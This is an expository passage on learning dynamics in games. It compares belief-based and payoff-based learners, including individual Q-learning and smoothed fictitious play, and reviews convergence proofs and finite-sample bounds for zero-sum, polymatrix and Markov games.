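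Sayin and colleagues first tested the rule on random zero-sum games with five states, three actions per player and a discount factor of 0.6. They ran it 20 times, with one set of transition probabilities for each column of the table. They report that in both cases the value estimates varied less between runs as they approached the equilibrium values.

The payoffs make this a good test of learning to estimate future payoffs. Before rescaling, the payoffs in state $s$ are random numbers multiplied by $\exp(s^2)$, so those in state 5 are about 8,000 times as large as those in state 4. After rescaling, the largest payoff is 1 and the immediate payoffs in the first four states are close to 0. The stage games in those states therefore consist almost entirely of estimated future payoffs. The players can estimate these correctly only if the values spread correctly from state 5.

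The simulations provide less evidence about what happens as the temperature falls to zero. In the vanishing-temperature case, the temperature starts at 0.07 and is still 0.066 after a million visits to a state. Halving it would take about $10^{98}$ visits. The estimates therefore came close to equilibrium at a nearly constant temperature of about 0.07, where the theorem's bound would be above 2. This suggests that the bound is very loose for this game, but the simulations do not test exact convergence.

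The larger simulations had 20 states, 10 actions per player and a discount factor of 0.5. The plots show player 2's value estimates and the sum of the two players' estimates in every state, for one example run of each case. These sums approached zero, which is direct evidence that the stage games became zero-sum. In both cases the temperature started at 0.1 and followed the same logarithmic schedule, with a final value of 0.02 in one case and zero in the other. Reaching 0.02 would take about $10^{363}$ visits, so in any feasible run the two cases have the same temperatures and differ only in their transition probabilities.

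### Games with identical interests

The players of an identical-interest Markov game receive the same payoff in every state, but their estimates of future payoffs can differ. Suppose that in some state they each earn 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise. Player 1 has chosen the first action 90 per cent of the time, and player 2 60 per cent. If each player values the state at the payoff from best responding to the other's average play, player 1 expects 0.6 and player 2 expects 0.9. Their estimated stage games for earlier states then no longer have identical interests.

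Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics*, avoid this by having each player value the state at the payoff from both players' average strategies. In the example, this is $0.9\times 0.6 + 0.1\times 0.4 = 0.58$ for both. Players who start with equal estimates therefore keep them equal. Baudin and Laraki prove that this form of fictitious play converges to the set of stationary equilibria in identical-interest games if the players keep returning to every state whatever they do.

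The value estimates in their procedure can move as fast as the beliefs. When one player moves towards a best response, the common payoff rises. It can fall when both players switch at once, but these losses shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. The value estimates therefore almost always rise towards the common payoff, and since payoffs are bounded, they must converge. Zero-sum games have no common payoff, and Baudin and Laraki's result for them requires the value updates to slow down relative to the beliefs.

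Baudin and Laraki's players know the game and see each other's actions. Baudin and Laraki describe learning from one's own payoffs as a harder problem, and say that fictitious play and its variants fail there because a player cannot form a belief about opponents it doesn't observe. But a player's action values can match a belief without the player forming one. The equation for the mismatch in a Markov game doesn't depend on whether the players' interests conflict, so the action values of payoff learners with slow value updates would also come to match a belief when the players' interests are identical.

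A convergence proof would still have to show what the beliefs converge to. Sayin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they expected their rule to converge in identical-interest games too. A year later, Baudin and Laraki listed convergence of the best-response form of value updating in these games as an open problem, even when players see each other's actions. The difficulty they identified is that the players' estimates do not keep their interests identical during learning.

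## More than two players and partly observed opponents

With one opponent, a belief assigns a probability to each of that opponent's actions. With several, a player can hold a separate belief about each opponent and multiply the probabilities, as if their actions were independent. Or it can hold a joint belief, which assigns a probability to every combination of the opponents' actions.

In fictitious play with many players, each player normally keeps a separate belief about each opponent. The player tallies each opponent's moves and plays a best response to the product of the frequencies, as in the formula in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *A Computationally Efficient Implementation of Fictitious Play for Large-Scale Games* (2015) points out that this assumes the opponents use fixed and statistically independent strategies. Against ten opponents with three actions each, separate beliefs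 contain 30 probabilities, while a joint belief over their combined actions contains 59,049.

### Joint and separate beliefs can disagree

Suppose two opponents both play heads in half the rounds and both play tails in the rest. Player 1 can bet that their coins will match, which pays 1 if they do and 0 if they don't.

| | Both heads | Both tails | One of each | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
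| **Joint belief** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Separate beliefs** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The bet wins every time, so a payoff learner values it at 1, as the joint belief does.

The opponents don't have to coordinate for this to happen. Suppose they toss separate biased coins, each showing heads with probability 0.9 in odd rounds and 0.1 in even rounds. The coins match in every round with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. Each coin shows heads half the time overall, so a player with separate beliefs about the two opponents still values the bet at 0.5. The moves are independent within each round but correlated over the whole run, because both opponents change their strategies at the same time.

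With several opponents, as with one, a belief learner can update every action's value directly, without storing its belief. The resulting values are those for a belief about the opponents' joint action. Marden, Arslan and Shamma (2009) developed this rule for large games in *Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia for potential games*. Their players also have inertia, a tendency to repeat their previous action. Play converges to a Nash equilibrium in pure actions in potential games, where a single function of everyone's actions rises whenever a player gains by changing its own action.

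### Payoff-based values match the joint belief

The proof for one opponent still works if the analyst treats all the opponents as a single opponent whose actions are combinations of their moves. The payoff matrix $R$ then has one column for each combination. The analyst's belief $p$ moves towards each round's distribution of combinations, and the mismatch $q-Rp$ decays as before. Each round's distribution is a product of the opponents' independent strategies, but $p$ averages these products over time, so it need not be a product itself.

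With two opponents, a short calculation shows when the difference matters. Let $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ be their current strategies, and let $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the running averages of those strategies. The correlation in the joint belief is $C(b,c)=p(b,c)-p_2(b)\,p_3(c)$. In the limiting equations, each average moves towards its current target, so

$$\frac{dC(b,c)}{dt} = -C(b,c) + \bigl(\sigma_2(b)-p_2(b)\bigr)\bigl(\sigma_3(c)-p_3(c)\bigr).$$

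Existing correlation decays at the same rate as the mismatch, and new correlation appears only while both opponents' strategies differ from their own past averages. If either opponent's strategy converges, the correlation decays to zero, and the payoff learner's values come to match separate beliefs too. A convergence proof can't assume this, though, because it has to prove that the strategies converge.

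Correlation can also make a payoff learner prefer an action that is never best against independent opponents. In the example with biased coins, suppose the agreement bet pays 0.7 instead of 1, and player 1 can also guess player 2's coin, which pays 1 if correct. If the opponents are independent and player 2 shows heads with probability $x$, the chance of agreement is a weighted average of $x$ and $1-x$, so it is no larger than the chance that the better guess is correct. Since the bet also pays less, no pair of separate beliefs about the opponents can make it the best action. A payoff learner nevertheless comes to value the bet at $0.7\times0.82=0.574$ and each guess at only 0.5.

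The bet is a mistake in any given round, because guessing heads in odd rounds and tails in even rounds wins 90 per cent of the time. But betting is the best single action for a player who doesn't notice the pattern.

A player who wants only the best guaranteed payoff doesn't have to choose between beliefs that let the other players correlate their moves and beliefs that don't. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) explains that the guarantee is the same under both. The worst case for any strategy is always a single combination of moves, which both kinds of belief allow.

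Correlation also weakens the guarantees that low regret provides with more than two players. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) states a standard result that if players randomise independently in every round, and none of them could have gained much by consistently replacing one action with another, their average joint play is close to a correlated equilibrium. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) relies on the same result. The earlier result that the players' separate averages are close to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games does not generally extend to more players.

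Players who keep their strategies fixed for many rounds avoid the problem, because no correlation builds up during those rounds. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) studies such players. Each player periodically tests its belief about the others against their observed actions. If the test rejects the belief, the player draws a new one at random and plays a smoothed best response to it. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) extends the approach to Markov games and also allows players who see only their own payoffs. Unlike payoff learners, these players hold a belief, and they use their payoffs to test it.

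### Polymatrix games

In a polymatrix game, a player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games, one with each opponent. The player has to use the same action $a$ in all of them:

$$r=\sum_j R_j(a,b_j).$$

Here $b_j$ is opponent $j$'s move and $R_j$ is the player's payoff matrix for its game with that opponent. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms are correlated. The action values are therefore

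$$q(a)=\sum_j\sum_b R_j(a,b)\,p_j(b),$$

and they depend only on the separate belief $p_j$ about each opponent. A joint belief gives the same values as the separate beliefs obtained from it, so a payoff learner's values come to match separate beliefs even if the opponents' moves stay correlated.

The agreement bet doesn't fit this form, because its payoff depends on how the two opponents' moves combine. Player 1 would be in a polymatrix game if it played matching pennies using the same coin against both opponents. Heads would then be worth $(2x-1)+(2y-1)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the opponents' probabilities of heads. This value doesn't depend on how often the opponents' coins agree.

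Kara and Başar (2025), in *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)*, use this property to simplify beliefs. In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends on how many opponents choose each action, but not on which opponents choose it. In aggregate fictitious play, players track only these counts. The resulting belief generally differs from separate beliefs about each opponent, but Kara and Başar prove that it gives the same action values if the game is also polymatrix, so players make the same moves as in ordinary fictitious play. In other anonymous games, the two rules can lead to different moves, and it is an open question whether aggregate fictitious play can converge where ordinary fictitious play does not.

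Counting also helps players who have to learn their payoffs. Kara and Başar simulated four players who each played rock-paper-scissors against all the others and received noisy payoffs. With three actions each, a player who distinguishes its opponents has to estimate 81 payoffs, while one who only counts how many opponents chose each action has to estimate 30. The counting players approached equilibrium faster than individual Q-learners and players who tracked each opponent. Their advantage over individual Q-learners is partly due to having more information, since individual Q-learners don't see anyone else's moves.

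The polymatrix form ensures that payoff-based values match separate beliefs, but it doesn't ensure convergence. Jordan's three-player game, in which each player wants to differ from the next, is polymatrix because each payoff depends on only one other player. *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria* (2026) includes it among the games where fictitious play fails. Under smoothed fictitious play, small deviations from uniform play change at a rate of $1/(4\tau)-1$, so they grow when the temperature $\tau$ is below 0.25. Individual Q-learners have the same threshold as smoothed fictitious play, as they do in Shapley's game.

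### Beliefs for the opponents a player sees, payoffs for the rest

In a large network, a player may see its neighbours' moves but not those of more distant players who also affect its payoff. Donmez and Sayin, in *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations*, combine belief-based and payoff-based learning for this case. (Experience-weighted attraction also combines the two, but it gives every opponent the same treatment.)

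The player splits each action value into two parts:

$$q(a)=q^{\text{seen}}(a)+q^{\text{unseen}}(a).$$

After each round, it calculates what every action would have earned from the opponents it saw, $m(a)=\sum_{j\ \text{seen}}R_j(a,b_j)$. It then updates the first part of every action's value as a belief learner would:

$$q^{\text{seen}}(a)\leftarrow q^{\text{seen}}(a)+\alpha\bigl(m(a)-q^{\text{seen}}(a)\bigr).$$

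For the action it took, it subtracts $m(a)$ from its payoff $r$. What remains must have come from the opponents it didn't see, so it uses the remainder in an individual Q-learning update:

$$q^{\text{unseen}}(a)\leftarrow q^{\text{unseen}}(a)+\min\Bigl\{1,\frac{\alpha}{\pi(a)}\Bigr\}\bigl(r-m(a)-q^{\text{unseen}}(a)\bigr).$$

The player chooses its next action by applying softmax to the sum of the two parts. It must know its payoff matrices for the opponents it sees, but it needs to know nothing about the others, including how many there are. The rule is smoothed fictitious play when the player sees every opponent and individual Q-learning when it sees none.

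Suppose player 1 plays matching pennies against players 2 and 3 at once, showing the same coin to both. It values both actions at 0, chooses between them with equal probability and has $\alpha=0.1$. All three players show heads, and player 1 earns 2. If it sees only player 2's coin, it knows that 1 of the 2 came from playing player 2 and that the other 1 came from another source.

| What player 1 sees | New value of heads | New value of tails |
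|---|---|---|
| **Both opponents** | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| **Player 2 only** | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| **Neither opponent** | 0.4 | 0 |

If player 1 had shown tails against the same moves, its new values would have been 0.1 and −0.3 when it saw only player 2, and 0 and −0.4 when it saw neither. In all three cases, the average over its own coin toss is 0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails. Observing an opponent removes some of the noise in the update without changing its expected value.

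### The convergence theorem

Donmez and Sayin prove convergence for zero-sum and potential polymatrix games, regardless of which players observe which others. In a zero-sum polymatrix game, the players' payoffs sum to zero. In a potential polymatrix game, whenever one player alone changes its action, its payoff changes by the same amount as a single function $\phi$ of everyone's actions. Identical-interest games have this property, with the common payoff as $\phi$.

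If every player follows the rule and the step sizes meet the standard conditions, the weighted averages of the players' actions approach the set of Nash distributions with probability one. The players' action values are also asymptotically belief-based, meaning that the mismatch between the values and these averages goes to zero. When no player observes any opponent, the theorem extends the Leslie and Collins result for individual Q-learning from two players to many.

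The proof again uses a Lyapunov function. In the two-player zero-sum proof, the quantity $V$ could be negative while the values matched no belief. Donmez and Sayin avoid this by adding the length of each player's mismatch $e_i$:

$$V=\sum_i\bigl[W(q_i)-\tau H(p_i)+|e_i|\bigr].$$

As before, $W(q_i)$ is player $i$'s best smoothed payoff and $p_i$ is the average of its play. A mismatch can lower $W(q_i)$ by at most the length of the mismatch, so the added term offsets this loss. $V$ is therefore never negative, and it falls at a rate of at least $V$.

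For potential games, the proof uses the sum of the potential $\phi$ and the players' entropy bonuses. This sum rises when the values match the beliefs. Each player's mismatch $e_i$ can reduce the rate of increase by up to $2|e_i|$. Subtracting $2|e_i|$ from the sum for each player offsets this reduction, because $|e_i|$ shrinks at the rate $|e_i|$. As in two-player identical-interest games, the proof doesn't show which Nash distribution the players approach.

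### How much observation helps

Donmez and Sayin tested the rule at a temperature of 0.25 on random games with four players and three actions each, in which every pair of players interacted. In each trial, they drew a random observation network in which each player saw each of the others with probability 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They ran 50 trials of a million rounds for each probability, and measured both the distance from equilibrium and the average mismatch.

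Both quantities fell towards zero in every case. Play converged fastest when every player observed all the others, slowest when no player observed any other, and at intermediate speeds when observation was partial. Donmez and Sayin plot the speed-up but give no number for it, and they leave a formula to future work.

When players saw all the moves, potential and zero-sum games converged at similar speeds. With partial or no observation, the potential games converged more slowly than the zero-sum games, and their mismatch also fell more slowly. Donmez and Sayin connect this to exploration. The equilibria of their zero-sum games were more mixed, so players kept trying all their actions, whereas in the potential games they used some actions only rarely.

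*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) studies another learning rule for polymatrix games, in which players see what they earn from each neighbour and also make payments to one another. Each player estimates the payoffs of all its actions by dividing by the probability of the action it chose, much as in individual Q-learning, but then updates its strategy with a gradient step instead of softmax. The convergence guarantee covers only the best round of the run, so later rounds may be further from equilibrium.

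### A belief learner against a payoff learner

Players of the same game may also learn in different ways, for example because only one of them can see the other's moves. Arslantas and colleagues prove convergence for such pairs in *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*. Their rules also cover a player who sees the opponent's move only in randomly chosen rounds and switches between belief-based and payoff-based updates accordingly.

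In one-state zero-sum games, any pair of these learners converges to equilibrium. The players can use different step sizes, as long as the ratio of the smaller to the larger approaches some positive number $d$. The earlier zero-sum proof doesn't work with unequal steps, because the two players' parts of the Lyapunov function change at different speeds and their payoffs no longer cancel. Arslantas and colleagues restore the cancellation by multiplying the faster player's part by $d$. They also subtract each player's equilibrium value, so that neither part can be negative.

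Games with several states are harder because different learning rules can push the estimated stage games further from zero-sum. The theorem for these games requires a discount factor below $d/2$, so even players with equal steps must give the next round less than half the weight of the current one. *Heterogeneous Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information* (2011) studied other mixtures of learners, but according to Arslantas and colleagues, its results apply only when the discount factor is zero, meaning that players ignore the future.

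The limit of $d/2$ comes partly from how the proof treats the slow value updates. Because the two players' value steps can differ by any amount, the proof bounds each player's error separately and adds the two bounds. Arslantas and colleagues note that they could obtain tighter error bounds if both players used the same value steps. The condition is sufficient for convergence, but the theorem does not show that learning fails above $d/2$.

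*On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Sayin and Cetiner, 2021) had given a weaker condition for two belief learners with different step sizes. The discount factor can be as large as the product of two ratios: the smaller belief step over the larger, and the smaller value step over the larger. If both ratios are 0.9, the limit is 0.81, compared with 0.45 in the later theorem. If the players use equal steps, the result covers every discount factor below 1.

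Arslantas and colleagues simulated a game with two states and two actions per player, using a discount factor of 0.3 and a temperature of 0.002. With equal step sizes, the theorem guarantees that each state's value estimate ends up within about 0.017 of its equilibrium value. They ran 30 trials of each of three pairings: a belief learner against a payoff learner, a belief learner against a player who saw half of the belief learner's moves, and two belief learners with different step sizes. The average estimates stayed within the theorem's bounds in all three cases. Convergence was faster when the less informed player saw half of its opponent's moves than when it saw none.

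## How long the match takes and what it costs

A proof that a payoff learner's values eventually match a belief doesn't establish how many rounds this takes. The initial mismatch has to die away, and the noise in individual payoffs has to average out. The noise usually takes much longer.

### Two speeds

In a one-state game, the mismatch follows $e_{k+1} = (1-\alpha_k)e_k + \alpha_k\omega_k$ whenever the cap on the step does not apply. Let the step be $\alpha_k = 1/(k+1)$ for $k = 1, 2$ and so on. Multiplying both sides by $k+1$ gives $(k+1)e_{k+1} = ke_k + \omega_k$. Each round therefore adds one noise term to a running total, and after $n$ rounds

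$$e_{n+1} = \frac{e_1 + \omega_1 + \dots + \omega_n}{n+1}.$$

After $n$ rounds, the starting mismatch has shrunk by a factor of $n+1$. In matching pennies, values of 0.5 and 0.1 had a mismatch of 0.42, of which 0.0042 is left after 99 rounds. If each noise term has a typical size of 1, the 99 terms partly cancel and add up to about 10. They therefore contribute about 0.1 to the mismatch, more than 20 times what remains of the starting mismatch.

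The version of fictitious play in the review by Ozdaglar and colleagues uses the same steps but starts from $k = 0$, so its first step is 1 and the first observation replaces the starting belief.

Steps that fall more slowly remove the starting mismatch faster but leave more noise. The table again assumes noise of typical size 1.

| Step in round $k$ | Starting mismatch left after 100 rounds | Noise after 100 rounds | Starting mismatch left after 10,000 rounds | Noise after 10,000 rounds |
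|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(k+1)^{-1}$ | 0.0099 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| $(k+1)^{-0.9}$ | 0.0025 | 0.11 | $2\times10^{-7}$ | 0.012 |
| $(k+1)^{-0.6}$ | $4\times10^{-7}$ | 0.18 | $10^{-43}$ | 0.045 |

A constant step of 0.01 halves the starting mismatch every 69 rounds, but the noise stays at about 0.07 forever. This can be a good tradeoff when the other players keep changing. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Q-Learning*, use constant steps so that players quickly discard outdated payoffs, because falling steps give a lot of weight to the distant past. Their players don't have to agree on when to revise their strategies. With suitable settings, play reaches an equilibrium with high probability in weakly acyclic games. In these games, from any pure strategies, some sequence of switches to best responses, one player at a time, leads to a pure equilibrium.

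### The price of a small probability

In individual Q-learning, the size of the noise depends on how often the player uses each action. Let $d$ be the typical difference between a payoff from action $a$ and the action's current value. With probability $\pi(a)$, the player moves the value by $\alpha/\pi(a)$ times this difference, and otherwise it leaves the value alone. The average squared noise is therefore about $d^2/\pi(a)$. With steps of $1/(k+1)$ and a constant $\pi(a)$, the noise in the value after $n$ rounds is about

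$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{\pi(a)\,n}}.$$

An ordinary average of the $\pi(a)n$ payoffs that the player has received from the action would have the same error. The division therefore wastes no data, but it makes the player learn about a rare action in a few very large jumps.

Lowering the temperature brings the Nash distribution closer to a Nash equilibrium but makes these jumps larger. The table is for a player with two actions whose values differ by 2, the largest gap that payoffs between −1 and 1 allow.

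| Temperature | Most the player can lose through smoothing | Probability of the worse action | Factor by which the division enlarges its step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.018 | 56 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.00034 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | $2\times10^{-9}$ | 490 million |

Halving the temperature halves the possible loss but roughly squares the factor in the last column.

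### The cap on the step

Suppose player 1 in matching pennies values heads at 1 and tails at −1, with a temperature of 0.25 and $\alpha = 0.01$. It then plays heads 99.97 per cent of the time. When it plays tails and wins 1, dividing $\alpha$ by the probability of tails gives a step size of about 30. This would raise the value of tails from −1 to about 59, although no action in this game can earn more than 1.

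The cap that Sayin and colleagues put on the step prevents this. It makes each new value a weighted average of the old value and a payoff, so an update can't take a value outside the range of possible payoffs. With a step of 1, the latest payoff replaces the old value, so tails is now worth 1. The jump is still large, because both actions now have the same value and player 1 goes from almost always playing heads to playing heads and tails with equal probability after a single round.

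The cap also interferes with the match. The player takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and then uses a step of $\min\{1, \alpha/\pi(a)\}$, so the expected rate at which the value moves is

$$\pi(a)\cdot\min\Bigl\{1, \frac{\alpha}{\pi(a)}\Bigr\} = \min\{\pi(a), \alpha\}.$$

Without the cap, every value would move at the rate $\alpha$. In the example, the value of heads still does, but before the jump the value of tails moves at a rate of 0.00034, about 30 times more slowly. The two values can then drift towards different beliefs, as they do under the plain payoff rule. The proof that the mismatch vanishes applies only once the cap has permanently stopped binding.

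Sayin and colleagues prove that this point always comes, but their guarantee can put it extremely late. In their smaller simulations, no value can exceed 2.5 in size, so two action values can differ by at most 5. With three actions, softmax gives each one a probability of at least $\exp(-5/\tau)/3$. The cap cannot bind once $\alpha$ is below this floor. At a temperature of 0.1 and with a step of $c^{-0.9}$ after $c$ visits to a state, this requires

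$$c^{0.9} \ge 3e^{50} \approx 1.6\times10^{22}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c \ge 5\times10^{24} \text{ or so}.$$

At a billion visits a second, that would take about 140 million years. At a temperature of 1, the same calculation gives fewer than 900 visits. At 0.0002, the final temperature in one of the simulations, the number of visits has about 12,000 digits.

The simulated values still came close to equilibrium because typical play is far from the worst case. The guarantee allows for one action being valued at −2.5 and the others at 2.5, a gap of 5. Near a mixed equilibrium, the actions a player uses have similar values. If one action is worth 0.3 less than each of the other two, it is played with probability 0.024 at a temperature of 0.1, and the cap stops binding after about 60 visits. Only one of the five states in these simulations had sizeable payoffs, so gaps close to 5 were very unlikely.

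If one action is much worse than the others, the cap may bind throughout any feasible run. This usually does little harm, since the player hardly ever uses the action and doesn't need to know exactly how bad it is. But if the opponent changes and the action becomes good, the player could take a very long time to find out.

### Bounds for a finite number of rounds

Recent work on zero-sum games bounds how far play is from equilibrium after a given number of rounds. The usual measure is the Nash gap, the total the two players could gain by each switching to a best response.

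The learning rule in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) uses the plain payoff rule with step $\alpha$ and moves strategies gradually towards the smoothed best response with a smaller step $\beta$. With constant steps in a one-state game, the expected Nash gap after $K$ rounds is at most

$$3\Bigl(1-\frac{\beta}{2}\Bigr)^{K} + C\,\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta} + 2\tau\log n,$$

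where $n$ is the larger number of actions and $C$ depends only on $n$. The first term is what remains of the starting error, the second is noise, and the third is the loss from smoothing. With steps proportional to $1/k$, the first two terms together fall like $1/K$. To bring them below $\varepsilon$, the players need a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

This rate is compatible with the $1/\sqrt{n}$ decay of the noise in the action values, even though it may look faster. The Nash gap with entropy bonuses included is zero at the Nash distribution and grows with the square of the distance from it, so an error of about $1/\sqrt{K}$ in the strategies adds only about $1/K$ to this gap.

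In Markov games, the corresponding number of rounds is about $1/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. According to the paper, the rate is slower because the players keep separate value estimates, so the stage games are not exactly zero-sum during learning.

These rates leave out a severe dependence on temperature. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives explicit constants for the same rule. With two actions and a temperature of 1, its theorem requires the strategy step to be at most about 1/19,000 of the value step. At a temperature of 0.1, the strategy step must be less than $1/10^{28}$ of the value step.

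To reach a true Nash equilibrium, the players must also lower the temperature in proportion to the gap $\varepsilon$ they want, because otherwise the smoothing term never shrinks. The bound then grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$. For two actions and a target gap of 0.1, it contains a factor of more than $10^{168}$. As with the cap, this happens because softmax gives bad actions exponentially small probabilities, and the bound covers the case where the player plays them that rarely.

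### Avoiding the exponential cost

Chen and colleagues remove the exponential by adding exploration. Each player moves its strategy towards a mixture of softmax and the uniform distribution, with a weight of $\tau$ on the uniform part, instead of towards softmax alone. With two actions and a temperature of $\tau = 0.1$, each action has a probability of at least 0.05. Reaching a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$ then takes about $\varepsilon^{-8}$ rounds, apart from logarithmic factors.

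The exponent comes from three terms in the bound. The loss from smoothing and exploration is proportional to $\tau$, so $\tau$ has to be proportional to $\varepsilon$. Noise in the values contributes a term proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}/\tau^{3/2}$, which is small enough only if $\alpha$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^5$. The values also lag behind the opponent's changing strategy, which adds a term proportional to $\beta/(\alpha\tau^2)$, so $\beta$ has to be proportional to $\varepsilon^8$. The starting error takes about $1/\beta$ rounds to die away, so halving the target gap multiplies the number of rounds by about 256.

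In *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024) get nearly the same exponent without adding exploration. They keep the Leslie and Collins division, but have each player change its strategy gradually, as Chen and colleagues do. Their bound is about $\varepsilon^{-(8+\nu)}$ rounds, where $\nu$ can be any positive number, though the constants get worse as $\nu$ gets smaller.

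Their argument shows why the worst case for softmax need not arise. Each strategy starts uniform and keeps a fraction $1-\beta$ of its old probabilities in every round, so after $K$ rounds no action's probability can be below $(1-\beta)^K/n$. The starting error also shrinks roughly like $(1-\beta)^K$, so the players can stop when this factor reaches about $\varepsilon$. At that point, every action has a probability of at least about $\varepsilon/n$, however small its softmax probability is. With three actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this lower bound is about 0.03.

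Faizal and colleagues also study players who know the payoff matrices and see each other's mixed strategies, which is more than a belief learner sees. These players need only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds. At a target gap of 0.1, the two bounds are roughly 100 and 100 million rounds, ignoring constants. Both are upper limits, so the difference between them may overstate how many extra rounds players need when they lack this information.

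Other payoff-based rules have better guarantees. Chen and colleagues report that the first bound for algorithms based on online mirror descent, which adjust strategies directly using estimated payoffs, was $\varepsilon^{-8}$ in one-state games. Later papers, up to 2026, lowered it to $\varepsilon^{-5}$ and then $\varepsilon^{-4}$. Chen and colleagues expect their own bounds can be improved too.

For Markov games, Chen and colleagues run the one-state rule in phases. Each player keeps its value estimates for the states fixed during a phase and updates them at the end. With the added exploration, the bound is again about $\varepsilon^{-8}$. Their theorem requires that play can reach every state from every other under any pair of deterministic stationary strategies, which rules out the earlier bonus game. The 2023 theorem allows that game because it requires only one pair of strategies under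 which play keeps reaching every state without a fixed cycle.

A player whose opponent plays a stationary strategy also gets within $\varepsilon$ of a best response in about $\varepsilon^{-8}$ rounds. Chen and colleagues say that this bound is not tight, because the player then faces an ordinary single-player problem.

### Whether these proofs still use beliefs

In the proof for individual Q-learning, the values come to match an average of the opponent's past smoothed best responses. Only the analyst computes this average. In the finite-time rules, the opponent plays such an average, because it moves its strategy a step towards its smoothed best response in each round.

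The proofs can therefore compare a player's values directly with the expected payoffs against the opponent's current strategy. Values that equal these payoffs are belief-based, and they are also correct. The proofs don't need a separate belief, but they do have to deal with a moving target. If $\pi$ is the opponent's strategy, $b$ is its smoothed best response and $w = q - R\pi$ is the player's error, then under the rule of Faizal and colleagues

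$$w_{k+1} = (1-\alpha_k)w_k + \alpha_k\omega_k - \beta_k R(b_k - \pi_k).$$

The first two terms are the same as in the mismatch equation, and the last comes from the change in the opponent's strategy. Because of this extra term, these proofs, unlike the proof for the mismatch, need the opponent's strategy to change slowly.

Neither of these results bounds how long the original individual Q-learning rule takes to converge. Under that rule, players immediately play the smoothed best response to their current values. According to the 2023 paper, Leslie and Collins proved only that it converges eventually.

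### Values from a function instead of a table

All these bounds assume that the player stores a separate value for each action in each state. In a game with a huge number of states, the player has to calculate the values with a function that has far fewer parameters, such as a weighted sum of a few features or a neural network. Changing one parameter then changes the values of many actions.

This can help or hurt the match. Suppose a player of matching pennies has one parameter $\theta$ and values heads at $\theta$ and tails at $-\theta$. These values add up to zero, so they match a belief whenever $\theta$ is between −1 and 1, even after a single payoff. If the player instead values heads at $\theta$ and tails at $2\theta$, the values match a belief only when $\theta$ is zero, however much experience the player has.

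Function approximation can also make learning unstable. Q-learning with a linear function may diverge even for a single player in an unchanging environment. *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by giving each player two main sets of parameters, one fast and one slow. The player updates the fast set from its payoffs. Each round, it moves the slow set a small step towards the fast set and applies softmax to the values from the slow set. It also keeps fixed copies of both sets during each phase of learning to estimate future payoffs. This rule slows the action values, whereas the rules for tables slow the strategies.

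They prove that, for linear functions and under further assumptions, the number of rounds needed to approach a Nash equilibrium grows only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$. They describe this as the first such bound for the players' final strategies when independent payoff learners use function approximation. Sayin and colleagues mention a 2021 algorithm by Guo and colleagues that also had finite-time guarantees with function approximation, but it required the two players to follow different update rules.

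The proof uses something very close to an implied belief. In a one-state game with a separate value for each action, let $\bar q$ be the slow values and suppose $\bar q = Rp$. The fast values approach $Rb$, where $b$ is the opponent's smoothed best response. Moving $\bar q$ a step towards $Rb$ is then the same as moving $p$ a step towards $b$, which is how a smoothed belief learner's belief changes on average.

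Recovering $p$ from $\bar q$ in this way requires an invertible payoff matrix, and the matrices of matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are not invertible. The recovered $p$ might also contain negative numbers, for which entropy is undefined. Chen and colleagues therefore build a Lyapunov function that doesn't require an exact match. In outline, the function adds each strategy pair's smoothed Nash gap to a squared distance from the players' actual values, and takes the smallest total over all pairs. This resembles the earlier Lyapunov functions that add a squared mismatch.

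The rule can be used with neural networks, but the theorem covers only linear functions. The exploration-based rule from 2024 has guarantees only for tables, and Chen and colleagues list extending it to function approximation as future work.
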